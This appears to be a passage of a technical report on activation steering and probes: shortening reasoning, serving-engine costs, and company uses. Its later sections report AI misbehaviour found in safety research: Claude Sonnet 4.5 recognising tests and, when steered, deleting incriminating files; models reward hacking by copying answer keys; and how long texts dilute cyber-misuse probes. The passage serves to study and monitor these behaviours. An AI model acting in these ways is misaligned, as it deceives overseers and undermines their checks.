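VERS seems to do more than remove words such as "Wait". When Vitenko adjusted VERS and a difference in means so that each removed about 90% of the doubtful paragraphs, VERS shortened the median reasoning by 55%, while the difference in means shortened it by 27%. Random vectors of the same length made answers longer. Vitenko didn't test whether the descriptions had to come from real activations, so feeding two handwritten descriptions to the second model might have produced a similar vector.

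### Stopping once the model has its answer

If a model already has the right answer, stopping it there saves the most compute. This differs from early exit by layer because every token still passes through the whole model. Researchers could train a probe to detect the stopping point by interrupting sample solutions at each paragraph break, forcing an answer, and labeling the activation there by whether that answer matched the final one. During inference, the software would end the reasoning once the probe's score passed a set threshold.

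There is evidence that activations contain some of this information. *Don't Overthink It* describes a linear probe that predicts reasoning length from activations on the prompt. In Vitenko's experiments, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned an answer about 60% of the time just before a doubtful paragraph and 22.5% of the time before an ordinary one. When the model was forced to answer just before a doubtful paragraph, it was already right in 42.6% of cases, and in 97% of those the check that followed did not change the answer.

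DEER has the model write a short trial answer at each "Wait" and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is above 0.95. It saved more tokens than any other method in the table, even counting the trial answers. Using a probe instead would avoid writing those answers, but either method could end the reasoning when the model has settled on a wrong answer that it would have corrected later.

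In Vitenko's test on 387 questions, the model reasoned until it gave the same answer at four consecutive paragraph breaks. Returning that answer was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model finish. Ending the reasoning there but letting the model write out its solution reduced accuracy by 3.9 points. When the model continued with VERS, it wrote 75% less additional reasoning and lost an estimated 0.3 points, though the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 2.7.

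A probe might avoid this loss if it could recognise the checks that correct mistakes. Vitenko trained one to predict whether such a check would come next. Given one paragraph break before a useful check and one other break, it ranked the useful one higher 84% of the time. However, only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. If a probe flagged 80% of these and 30% of the others, no more than about 5% of the flagged episodes would be useful. Vitenko found that switching off steering wherever the probe predicted a useful check made the model no more accurate than switching it off at the same share of breaks chosen at random, and saved fewer tokens.

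### Harder problems need more of their checks

Vitenko found that VERS did not reduce accuracy on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, but reduced it by 2.0 points on the fourth and 8.2 on the fifth. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points in the 1.7B model and also fell in larger models, by 3.2 points at 8B, 5.4 at 30B and 5.6 at 235B. VERS saved between 11% and 23% of the tokens on these problems, less than on ordinary ones. With VERS at full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. SEAL, DEER and bans on doubt words also had lower estimated accuracy than the unchanged model on these problems, although some of the losses could be due to chance.

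These results seem to conflict with the AIME gains from Efficiency Steering. The models differ, and Efficiency Steering adds its vector only once, so it may remove fewer useful checks. It also saved only 10% of QwQ's tokens on AIME 2025. Vitenko tested more problems and reported the uncertainty, so the losses are the safer guide for anyone who needs correct answers to hard questions.

Steering can help a model solve hard problems if it is designed to promote progress rather than brevity. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which possible next steps made progress. They used these judgements to build a bank of steering vectors for different situations. The software steers only when the model is unusually uncertain how to begin its next step, using a vector from the most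 similar situation. Qwen3-4B's accuracy per attempt on AIME 2025 rose from 63.3% to 70.0%. Sampling more randomly at uncertain tokens, without steering vectors, produced half of that gain.

### Prompts, limits and training

Instructing the model to be concise is easier than using any of these methods. On all 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test set, VERS reduced Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points. A two-sentence instruction to solve concisely reduced token use by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On the 322 questions used in earlier experiments, which were much harder for the model, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

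Engineers can also set a token limit, which caps the compute used per response. In Yawei Li and colleagues' tests of the 7B model on MATH-500, correct answers averaged 2,605 tokens and wrong ones about 8,300, so a moderate limit would mostly cut off answers that were going to be wrong. On AIME 2024, however, correct answers averaged 5,539 tokens, so the same limit could stop loops on ordinary problems but also cut off correct solutions to hard ones.

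Training for short reasoning usually saves more tokens than steering. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and subtracting 0.001 for each token beyond the shortest correct answer in the group. On MATH-500, this cut the 14B model's token use by 45% and its accuracy by 1.0 point, while steering cut them by 24% and 1.2 points. Training cut the 7B model's token use by 67% but its accuracy by 5.4 points, so a careless choice of reward or training time can reduce accuracy substantially.

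Steering can generate data for training a model to reason more briefly. In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a length vector by comparing prompts that ask for long and short reasoning. They steered with it at several strengths to generate solutions of different lengths, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the model on gradually shorter examples. When correct answers weren't available to check against, they kept problems on which all the solutions gave the same answer. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that rule kept 5,655 of 6,838 problems, and 99.9% of the answers were right.

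This table compares their method with prompting and with two kinds of reinforcement learning, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 81.9% | 6,564 |
| Prompt for efficient reasoning | 76.5% | 5,251 |
| S3-CoT | 81.3% | 5,487 |
| LASER-DE, reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 2,880 |
| ShorterBetter, reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 1,760 |

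S3-CoT loses much less accuracy than the prompt does, but LASER-DE saved more than three times as many tokens as S3-CoT while losing one point of accuracy. Du and colleagues used only grade-school problems for training, which may have limited the token savings on competition problems.

A controlled experiment by Vitenko shows that steering can produce training data that teaches a model to write shorter solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its shortest correct steered solutions reduced token use by 33.2% on 1,000 new problems, with a loss of 0.9 points. Fine-tuning it on its shortest correct ordinary solutions reduced token use by only 0.2%. The model trained on steered solutions doesn't need steering during inference, so a serving engine can run it like any other model.

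### Steering the draft model

Steering can also speed up speculative decoding when a separate small model, rather than the large model's own early layers, drafts the tokens. In *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding*, Berdoz, Rheinboldt and Wattenhofer (2026) steer the draft model so that the large model accepts more of its tokens. Each time the large model checks a draft, their method combines its activations from three layers into one vector. It then multiplies this vector by a learned matrix and adds the result as a constant inside every MLP block of the draft model.

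The check keeps the large model's output distribution exactly the same. If the draft model gives token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the software accepts a proposed x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Acceptance contributes min(p(x), q(x)) to the probability of x and replacement contributes max(0, p(x) − q(x)), for a total of p(x).

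Suppose the large model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Rome" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The software accepts three quarters of the "Paris" proposals, so it outputs "Paris" 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. It accepts every "Rome" proposal and replaces each rejected "Paris" with "Rome", so it outputs "Rome" the other 40% of the time. Overall, it accepts 80% of the proposals. If steering changed the draft model's probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35, the software would accept 95% and still output "Paris" 60% of the time. This requires the software to use the steered draft model's probabilities in the check and to leave the large model unsteered.

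Berdoz and colleagues compared their method with the original draft model and with one they had only fine-tuned to imitate the large model. The figures are averages over five tasks with random sampling, and the speed-ups are relative to ordinary speculative decoding:

| Large model and draft model | Tokens per check, original → steered | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
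| Vicuna 13B, Llama 160M | 1.88 → 2.96 | 1.32 times | 1.61 times |
| Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 0.6B | 3.86 → 4.26 | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 0.6B | 3.97 → 4.28 | 1.03 times | 1.06 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.91 → 5.00 | 0.97 times | 1.00 times |

Steering helps most when the draft model is small and predicts the large model's output poorly. It gave no speed-up when Llama 3.2 1B drafted for Llama 3.1 8B, because the smaller model already predicts the larger one well. The method depends on an earlier finding that a model's activations contain information about tokens it hasn't written yet. Training determines how this information is used, so nobody has to identify what any part of the steering vector represents.

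## The cost of interventions in serving engines

Steering that shortens answers saves time only if the engine still generates tokens at close to its normal speed. If steering cuts the number of tokens by a fraction s and the generation speed by a fraction o, decoding takes (1 − s) / (1 − o) times as long as before. A steering vector that cuts tokens by 20% therefore saves no time if it also cuts speed by 20%.

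In published tests, interventions slow inference by between about 1% and more than 30%, even though adding a vector at one layer takes only about one four-millionth of Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from the way serving engines organise their work, which makes it hard to change a model's computation partway through.

### Python hooks and recorded operations

Researchers usually steer with a hook, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook takes the layer's output, adds a steering vector and passes the result to the next layer. This is easy in an experiment with one prompt, because every token in the output belongs to the same request.

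Serving engines avoid running Python between layers. Each layer consists of several GPU operations, and the CPU needs a few microseconds to start each one. When a small model generates a single token, the GPU often finishes an operation before the CPU has started the next. *Inside vLLM* (Gordić, 2025) explains that vLLM avoids this delay by recording the whole sequence of GPU operations at startup, once for each of several batch sizes. It then replays the recording, called a CUDA graph, whenever it runs the model.

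A replay contains only GPU operations, so it skips the Python hook. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary hooks run only in "eager mode", where the engine starts every operation separately instead of replaying a recording. The paper's plug-in, from IBM, builds the steering operation into the recording. The operations in a recording are fixed, but the numbers they read from memory can change. For example, a recording could always add the contents of a buffer at layer 16. Before each replay, the software could fill that buffer with the right vector for each token, or with zeros for users who want no steering. The paper reports little overhead in decode, and each request can set its own vector, layers and strength.

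### Finding each user's tokens

An engine also mixes tokens from many users in one pass, so the software must work out which tokens to steer. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in for vLLM that the UK government publishes, does this in five steps:

1. A user sends a request with a steering vector, a strength and a list of layers attached.
2. The plug-in removes these extras from the request, installs hooks on the model if there are none yet, and sends the vector to every GPU.
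3. vLLM joins the tokens of all current requests into one long list. It also keeps a list of the positions where each request's tokens begin and a list of the requests' names in the same order.
4. When a steered layer finishes, the hook uses these two lists to find the tokens of each request that has a vector.
5. It adds the vector to those tokens and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose Ann has just sent a five-token prompt, while Ben and Cal are waiting for the next token of an answer. The list has seven tokens, and the three requests start at positions 0, 5 and 6. If only Ben wants steering, the hook changes the token at position 5. In the next pass, Ann's request contributes only one token, so the starting positions become 0, 1 and 2, and the hook has to change the token at position 1. The software repeats this lookup for every pass.

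Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix across GPUs, which add up their partial results after each block so that they all have the same residual stream. The plug-in adds the vector on every GPU after this sum. If only one GPU added it at that point, the copies of the stream would differ. If four GPUs each added it before the sum, the vector would be four times as strong as intended.

The plug-in works on models as large as Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights. In its developers' tests, running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations took just under two minutes with Gemma 3 27B on two H100 GPUs and about four and a half minutes with Kimi-K2.5 on 16. They also generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B while saving the activations of one layer. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, the library most researchers use, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens,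 a popular interpretability tool. A newer version of nnsight, a competing tool, matched it on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. The plug-in was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which saved no activations. All these tests measured reading activations, which requires moving data off the GPU, so they provide little evidence about how much steering slows inference.

### Throughput with and without steering

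The most detailed measurements of steering come from Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, another tool built on vLLM. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on one Nvidia A6000 with problems from the MATH dataset. Their vectors contained only zeros, so the answers stayed the same length but the engine did all the work of steering. For many requests they used vLLM's continuous batching, which has no fixed batch size because new requests join as others finish. These are the speeds for answers of up to 2,048 tokens:

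| What the engine added | One request, tokens per second | Loss | Many requests, tokens per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8 | – | 7,563 | – |
| One vector at one layer | 58.6 | 13.6% | 7,244 | 4.2% |
| One vector at all 28 layers | 56.8 | 16.2% | 7,074 | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 52.3 | 23.0% | 6,854 | 9.4% |

For a single request, steering one layer added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 14.7, and steering all 28 layers added 2.8. Most of the added time therefore seems to come from fixed bookkeeping at each step, which can be spread over many requests. The losses were larger for answers of up to 128 tokens, at 10% to 19% with many requests and up to 34% with one.

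The unsteered speed for one request is suspiciously low. Each token took 14.7 milliseconds, but an A6000 can read the model's roughly 3 GB of weights in about 4 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues turn CUDA graphs off in their sample code, and the slow baseline suggests they did the same for the comparison. If so, a company that normally uses CUDA graphs would lose more speed than the table shows, because it would also have to turn them off.

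The paper's headline result is that EasySteer ran 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two older steering tools, pyreft and repeng. Steering still slowed vLLM down, since unsteered vLLM ran 11.6 and 23.9 times as fast as the same two tools. Most of EasySteer's advantage comes from vLLM's handling of many requests. With a single request, EasySteer was only 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the older tools.

Other reports give smaller losses of speed. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) steered Phi-3-mini with Stolfo and colleagues' method for improving instruction following. Their example took 25.1 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers, 2.71 in vLLM with steering and 2.67 in vLLM without it, a loss of 1.5%. This was a demonstration, not a test under heavy load. In an informal comment, the developer of a modified version of vLLM puts the loss at about 2.7% for Gemma 3 27B with 32 requests at a time. A smaller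 loss is plausible for a model of that size because each step takes longer, so the fixed bookkeeping is a smaller share of the total time.

Steering can still save time overall despite losses of this size. Xu and colleagues used EasySteer to run SEAL, which steers reasoning models away from reflection. On MATH-500, SEAL cut the 1.5B model's tokens by 22.5% and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4%. If steering one layer slows decoding as much as in the table, decoding would take about 19% less time on a busy server but only 10% less for a single user. The actual overhead may differ, since SEAL combines three vectors and adds them only at blank lines.

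### What vLLM supports by itself

vLLM has a built-in way to read activations but not to change them. The documentation page vLLM's *extract hidden states* shows how to save the residual stream at chosen layers. An engineer switches this on through the settings for speculative decoding, as if it were a draft model, so it probably can't run alongside a real one. vLLM stores the saved activations in the same paged memory system as the KV cache, which keeps batching and the reuse of earlier prompts working. The repository for IBM's *vLLM.hook* points out that the feature loads a draft component, which leaves less memory for the KV cache.

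Reading activations can slow the engine more than steering does. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* measured how fast Qwen3-4B processed prompts on an A100. With one request at a time, vLLM's built-in extraction reduced the speed by 20.4%, while DMI reduced it by 14.0% and collected more data. The gap between the tools was much wider in large batches.

How much an intervention slows inference depends on how much data leaves the GPU. Ko and Chen tested a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The detector used only selected attention heads and raised the running time by about 1%, from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, while asking a language model to check the prompt raised it by 9%. Conditional steering could add even less time, because the software can compare the activation with the condition vector on the GPU without exporting it.

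### Cached prefixes

When many requests begin with the same instructions, an engine reuses the keys and values it computed for those instructions in the first request, but steering can make this reuse incorrect. vLLM splits the KV cache into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and gives each block an identifying code. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the code depends on the block's tokens, the previous block's code, the identity of any LoRA adapter, any images, and an optional text called a cache salt. Steering vectors are not on this list.

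Suppose Ann's request adds a formality vector at layer 16 to every token, and Ben's request starts with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions but has no steering. The codes match, so the engine reuses Ann's cache for Ben. Every layer after the sixteenth attends to steered keys and values, and Ben's answer may be somewhat formal. If Ben's request arrives first, Ann's answer gets less steering than it should. The engine gives no warning, and the error depends on which request arrives first, so it could be hard to track down.

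An engineer can prevent this by giving each combination of vector, layer and strength its own salt. vLLM includes the salt in the code of the first block, and each later code depends on the one before, so requests with different salts share no cached blocks. But the engine must then process the instructions and store their cache once for every combination. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for 2,000 tokens takes 250 MiB, so twenty combinations would take 4.9 GiB and leave less memory for other users' requests.

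Steering only the tokens the model generates avoids these copies, because the cache for the instructions is the same for all users. Panickssery and colleagues' method allows this because it adds the vector only after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues' original method changes the start of the prompt, so the software would have to cache everything that follows separately.

Even then, steering can carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next. vLLM also saves the blocks that hold the model's answers, and each answer becomes part of the next prompt. If the user switches steering off between turns, the engine may still reuse the steered keys and values. If it has deleted those blocks to free memory, it recomputes the keys and values without steering. The same conversation can therefore continue differently depending on how busy the server is.

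### Drafts for a steered model

Steering can also reduce the speedup from speculative decoding. The output stays correct as long as the software steers the large model while it checks the draft, but the large model will reject more tokens from a draft model that imitates the unsteered model. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of acceptance if the ones before it were accepted. Each check then produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 tokens on average. If steering lowers the chance to 60%, each check produces 2.31 tokens on average, a drop of 31%. That would be a bigger loss than most that Xu and colleagues measured.

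How much the acceptance rate of draft tokens falls depends on the steering vector. A vector that changes a few words per answer would hardly lower it, but one that switches the language could cause most drafts to be rejected. The vLLM project recommends training a draft model for each large model because the two need to agree closely, so a permanently steered model may also need its own. Speculative decoding helps most when a server has spare capacity, so lower acceptance would also matter most then.

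Some newer draft models, such as those of EAGLE-3, take activations from three layers of the large model as input. If at least one of those layers comes after the steered one, the draft model would receive some information about the steering. This could help it follow the change, as in Berdoz and colleagues' experiments with steered draft models. But those draft models were trained to use such information, and one trained only on unsteered activations might do worse.

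### Running a sparse autoencoder

Amplifying an SAE feature takes no more computation than adding any other vector. Xu and colleagues' tool copies the feature's column from the SAE's decoder, the matrix that turns features back into activations, and discards the rest. In a standard SAE, clamping takes one more dot product, with the feature's row of the encoder. If the SAE keeps only the few most active features on each token, the software has to compute every feature to check whether the chosen one is among them.

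Monitoring every feature takes far more time and computation. For an SAE with 65,536 features on Llama-3.1-8B, an A100 needs about 0.27 milliseconds per step to read the encoder's 537 MB, which adds 3.6% to the step time for a single user. Large batches don't help much, because the encoder also adds about 3.4% to the arithmetic for each token. An SAE with eight times as many features would add over a quarter to both the time and the arithmetic, and running the smaller SAE at all 32 layers would more than double them. With a standard SAE, monitoring only twenty features avoids nearly all of this overhead, because the engine can compute just those twenty rows of the encoder.

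Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction takes even more compute, because the software must also multiply by the decoder. A single token needs only the decoder columns for its active features, but a large batch will use many more columns.

### Vectors, edited weights and adapters

Engineers can avoid the hooks by building the change into a bias term or a weight matrix, as in GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen. The engine then runs the model like any other, with CUDA graphs and correct prefix caching. But each behaviour needs its own copy of the model, and twenty copies of Llama-3.1-8B would take 320 GB, compared with 160 KiB for twenty steering vectors.

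Different users can use different LoRA adapters with a single copy of the model. Serving engines also support adapters much better than steering vectors. In vLLM, each request can specify an adapter, and the hash that identifies cached blocks includes the adapter's ID.

| Method | Extra work for the engine | Can differ between users | Prefix caching in vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added at run time | One addition and the bookkeeping | Yes, including its strength | Needs a separate salt for each setting |
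| Vector in a bias term | One addition | Only with another copy of the model | Works normally |
| Edit to the weights | None | Only with another copy of the model | Works normally |
| Separate LoRA adapter | Two thin matrix products and the adapter bookkeeping | Yes | Works normally |

An engineer can sometimes get this support by writing a steering vector v as a rank-1 adapter. The adapter adds (s·h)v to a matrix's output, where h is the matrix's input and s is a vector the engineer chooses. If one entry of h is nearly constant, s can select that entry and scale it to about 1, so the adapter adds almost exactly v at every token. With one of the nearly constant activations that Syed found in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the strength would vary by only about 0.03. This works only in layers that have such an entry.

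Editing the weights adds the least overhead when every user should get the same behaviour. Adapters fit existing engines best when there is a fixed set of options, such as five tones of voice. Adding a steering vector at runtime is worth the extra trouble mainly when the strength has to change between requests, or when steering should apply to only some tokens.

A program that serves one person on one computer avoids most of these difficulties. Goedecke's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* describes DwarfStar 4, an engine that runs only DeepSeek-V4-Flash and has steering built in. The engine's developer, antirez, argues that steering at run time can do less damage than editing the weights because the user can switch it on only when needed. At launch, the main example of steering was a control for how much the model writes, which Goedecke notes a prompt can also do.

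## What AI companies do with these methods in practice

Steering a model in a public service would expose every customer to the side effects, whereas someone who steers a model on their own computer is the only person affected. AI companies have still tried steering in a public demonstration and in safety tests before release. In live products, the best-documented tools are probes.

### Golden Gate Claude

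In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had found millions of features in the model, including one that was active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic added this feature's vector to the model's internal representation of every word. The model's responses then mentioned the bridge whatever the user asked. Willison (2024) saved part of one response, a recipe in which the cook melts chocolate into the "salty ocean air" and pours it over the bridge.

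Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the model as a research demo that was online for 24 hours. The demo came with a notice that users should not expect reasonable responses.

The demonstration let anyone see that the feature had a causal effect in a large commercial model. It also showed that Anthropic could serve a steered model to the public, at least for a day. It gave much less evidence about whether steering is a good way to control a product. Anthropic picked one feature with an amusing effect and steered with it so strongly that it spoiled ordinary answers. A prompt could probably have produced a similar character, since Anthropic later found prompting about as effective as feature steering in a small comparison on the same model.

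### Steering in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic found a more practical use for steering in 2025, while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. One test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong and suggest that nobody will notice. In one, the model works for a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. The model learns that a scan may expose its own part in this, and that it can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

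Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the document that describes the model's tests, reports that it did nothing wrong in any of the 100 scenarios. But it also remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time. If the model behaved well only because it recognised a test, it might behave worse with real users. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress that recognition:

1. Compare the final model with a version from earlier in training, and select four SAE features that had become more active on tests of this kind. One had the label "Fake or suspicious content".
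2. Add six more features, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream".
3. Make four more vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. For example, subtract the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".
4. Steer against one vector at a time, at every token. Choose a strength that has a visible effect without making the answers incoherent.
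5. Do the same with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features.

Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often in the honeypots. Its effect on behaviour varied between sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
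| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a rise from 0% to roughly 8% and concludes that the original tests had been measuring awareness of being tested. This is a fair summary of the strongest result, but most vectors produced rates between 0% and 5%. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering. In the research sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time. Anthropic concludes more narrowly that the newer model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also genuinely improved.

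The random features caused no misbehaviour, so a disturbance of that length was not enough on its own to cause it. But this control does not cover the vectors from prompt pairs, which Anthropic did not rescale to the same length. Nanda and colleagues say one of those vectors worked best. A control matched by its effect on unrelated text, like Luo and colleagues', would have been stricter.

According to Anthropic, steering may also have caused some of the misbehaviour by making the model reason less well. In the scenario about the students, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for the model's natural misbehaviour. The unsteered model had refused in the same scenario without mentioning a test. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model can recognise a test without saying so, and that this affects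 what it does.

Anthropic also steered the model in longer conversations, in which another AI played the user and set up the situation. Steering against several of the vectors made the model mention testing less often and behave worse. For example, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while stating that this broke the rules. In most of the extra misbehaviour, the model followed harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

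To see whether the features mattered without steering, Anthropic sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model, 1,000 in all. The activations of the four original features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which answers would be bad, so they can explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour between answers.

A related test in the same audit changed the logits instead of the activations. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same text and chose each token using

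amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If the new model gives a word a logit of 5 and the old one gives it 3, then α = 1 raises it to 7. This exaggerates the changes between the two models. Mentions of testing appeared more often and earlier in the amplified model's answers. Its answers were also blunter with users who had their facts wrong, and sometimes offered "a reality check". A developer could use this method to notice a trend before it becomes obvious, but it requires running two models.

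An audit avoids most of the problems of using steering in a product. Throughput matters little with only 100 prompts, and no customer receives the steered answers. The usual alternatives to steering also work less well in an audit. A prompt that insists a scenario is real may make the model more suspicious, and Nanda and colleagues point out that scenarios realistic enough to fool a capable model are very difficult to write.

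The problem has continued in newer models. Anthropic reports in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations appear to distinguish tests from real use in most cases. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching closely.

### Probes in Gemini

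*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that such probes now run in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The alternative was to have a second language model read every request, which could double the cost of the service if that model were as capable as Gemini. A probe reuses activations that Gemini has already computed in a middle layer, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

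On test prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro as the monitor, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for the language-model monitor, but none improved it significantly, so a badly worded prompt probably doesn't explain the result. Their measure of accuracy gives the most weight to false alarms. This suits a service whose users ask many harmless questions about programming and security, but a company more worried about missed attacks might rank the monitors differently.

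The most accurate system combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe classified a request by itself when its score was very low or very high, and a language model read only the requests in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reading about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. A cheaper version still had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash read about 2% of the requests.

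Long texts caused the most trouble. Suppose that 50 tokens of a request are about an attack and score 8 each, while every other token scores −1. In a 200-token request, the average score is 1.25, and the probe correctly flags the request. In a 10,000-token request with the same 50 tokens, the average falls to −0.96, and the probe misses the attack. Training on long texts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised the cost of training more than tenfold. They instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One design takes the highest score in the text, which does not fall as the text gets longer. Another averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger the probe.

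After these changes, attackers who adjusted their attack each time it failed still succeeded about as often as before. The study covered only requests, so it did not test whether probes can catch harmful answers.

By the test applied throughout this report, this success depended little on understanding mechanisms, because engineers can train such a probe from labelled examples without knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack or uses that information. The probes do not make Gemini faster, but they replace a monitor that would use far more compute.

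### The cost of monitoring every token

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI measured the effect of a probe on a serving engine. They built the probe for the company's model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 weights, compared with Beam's 501 billion. It reads Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so it can raise an alarm while Beam is still writing.

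They trained it on over a million separately labelled passages from conversations in which an AI agent uses tools. A conversation can contain a harmful request followed by a harmless refusal, so a probe trained on one label for the whole conversation might learn to flag the refusal too.

They set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The comparison may favour the probe. A language model wrote the training labels, and if the same procedure labelled the test passages, the probe had a chance to learn its labelling patterns, while Kimi K3 presumably did not.

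A false-alarm rate of 5% would also be too high for most services. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were harmful, a probe that caught 93% of those and flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 5,090 alarms, and only 93 would be correct. The false-alarm rate should be lower for ordinary conversations than for ones chosen for their difficulty, but the example shows why Google's engineers pass uncertain cases to a second monitor.

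With 64 users at a time, the probe reduced SGLang's throughput by 0.6%. This figure excludes the extra GPU the probe ran on. If Beam ran on eight GPUs, a ninth would add 12.5% to the hardware, though one GPU could perhaps run the probes for several copies of the model. Running a second large language model would normally take much more hardware.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that others had designed against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. A service that streams its answers would have to flag attacks earlier, because by the end the user has already read the text. The attackers in the replay also couldn't adapt to the probe, and the Gemini probes failed to stop attackers who adapted.

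Software that runs probes on live traffic has to handle failures well, in addition to being fast on average. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system whose design goals come from running probes this way. A probe that finds a problem should be able to stop the request before the model generates the next token. A probe that only observes must never delay the user, so it loses data if it falls behind. The software must also keep each user's data separate and report an error if it is incompatible with the serving engine, because otherwise a probe could read the wrong activations and still appear to work.

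### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools under the name Silico, has applied probes to reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing what the developer wanted, such as by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max did this in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark.

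These rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests, noticing that a task is an evaluation, and reproducing a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently. Many developers would worry less about some of these than about tampering with a grader.

To find a signal for reward hacking, Goodfire computed a difference-in-means direction from simple, artificial code examples. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this direction most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. Neither passage contains the kind of code used to compute the direction, so they are reasonable evidence that it represents something like cheating and not just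 a feature of the examples. This check is useful, and many of the steering studies could have added it with little extra work.

Goodfire says that its probes catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the chain of thought, and that they work well on data unlike their training data. It also argues that having a second language model check every attempt is slow and too expensive at the scale of modern training. The cost argument is convincing, given the measurements from Google and Reflection AI. However, Goodfire sells monitoring tools, and its accuracy comparison depends on how it defined a hack and how well it set up the rival monitor. Accuracy tests by a customer or a competitor would be more persuasive.

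Goodfire suggests that developers could use these monitors during training, for example to pause a run or to find tasks that can't be solved honestly. Stopping a bad run early could save compute. Using the probe's score as part of the reward would be riskier, because training might favour hacks that the probe doesn't detect.

### Steering in products for the general public

None of this work involves steering a general-purpose product. Golden Gate Claude was a demonstration, the steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 was for testing, and the probes in Gemini only read activations. DwarfStar 4 lets users steer a model, but it is an engine for people who run the model themselves.

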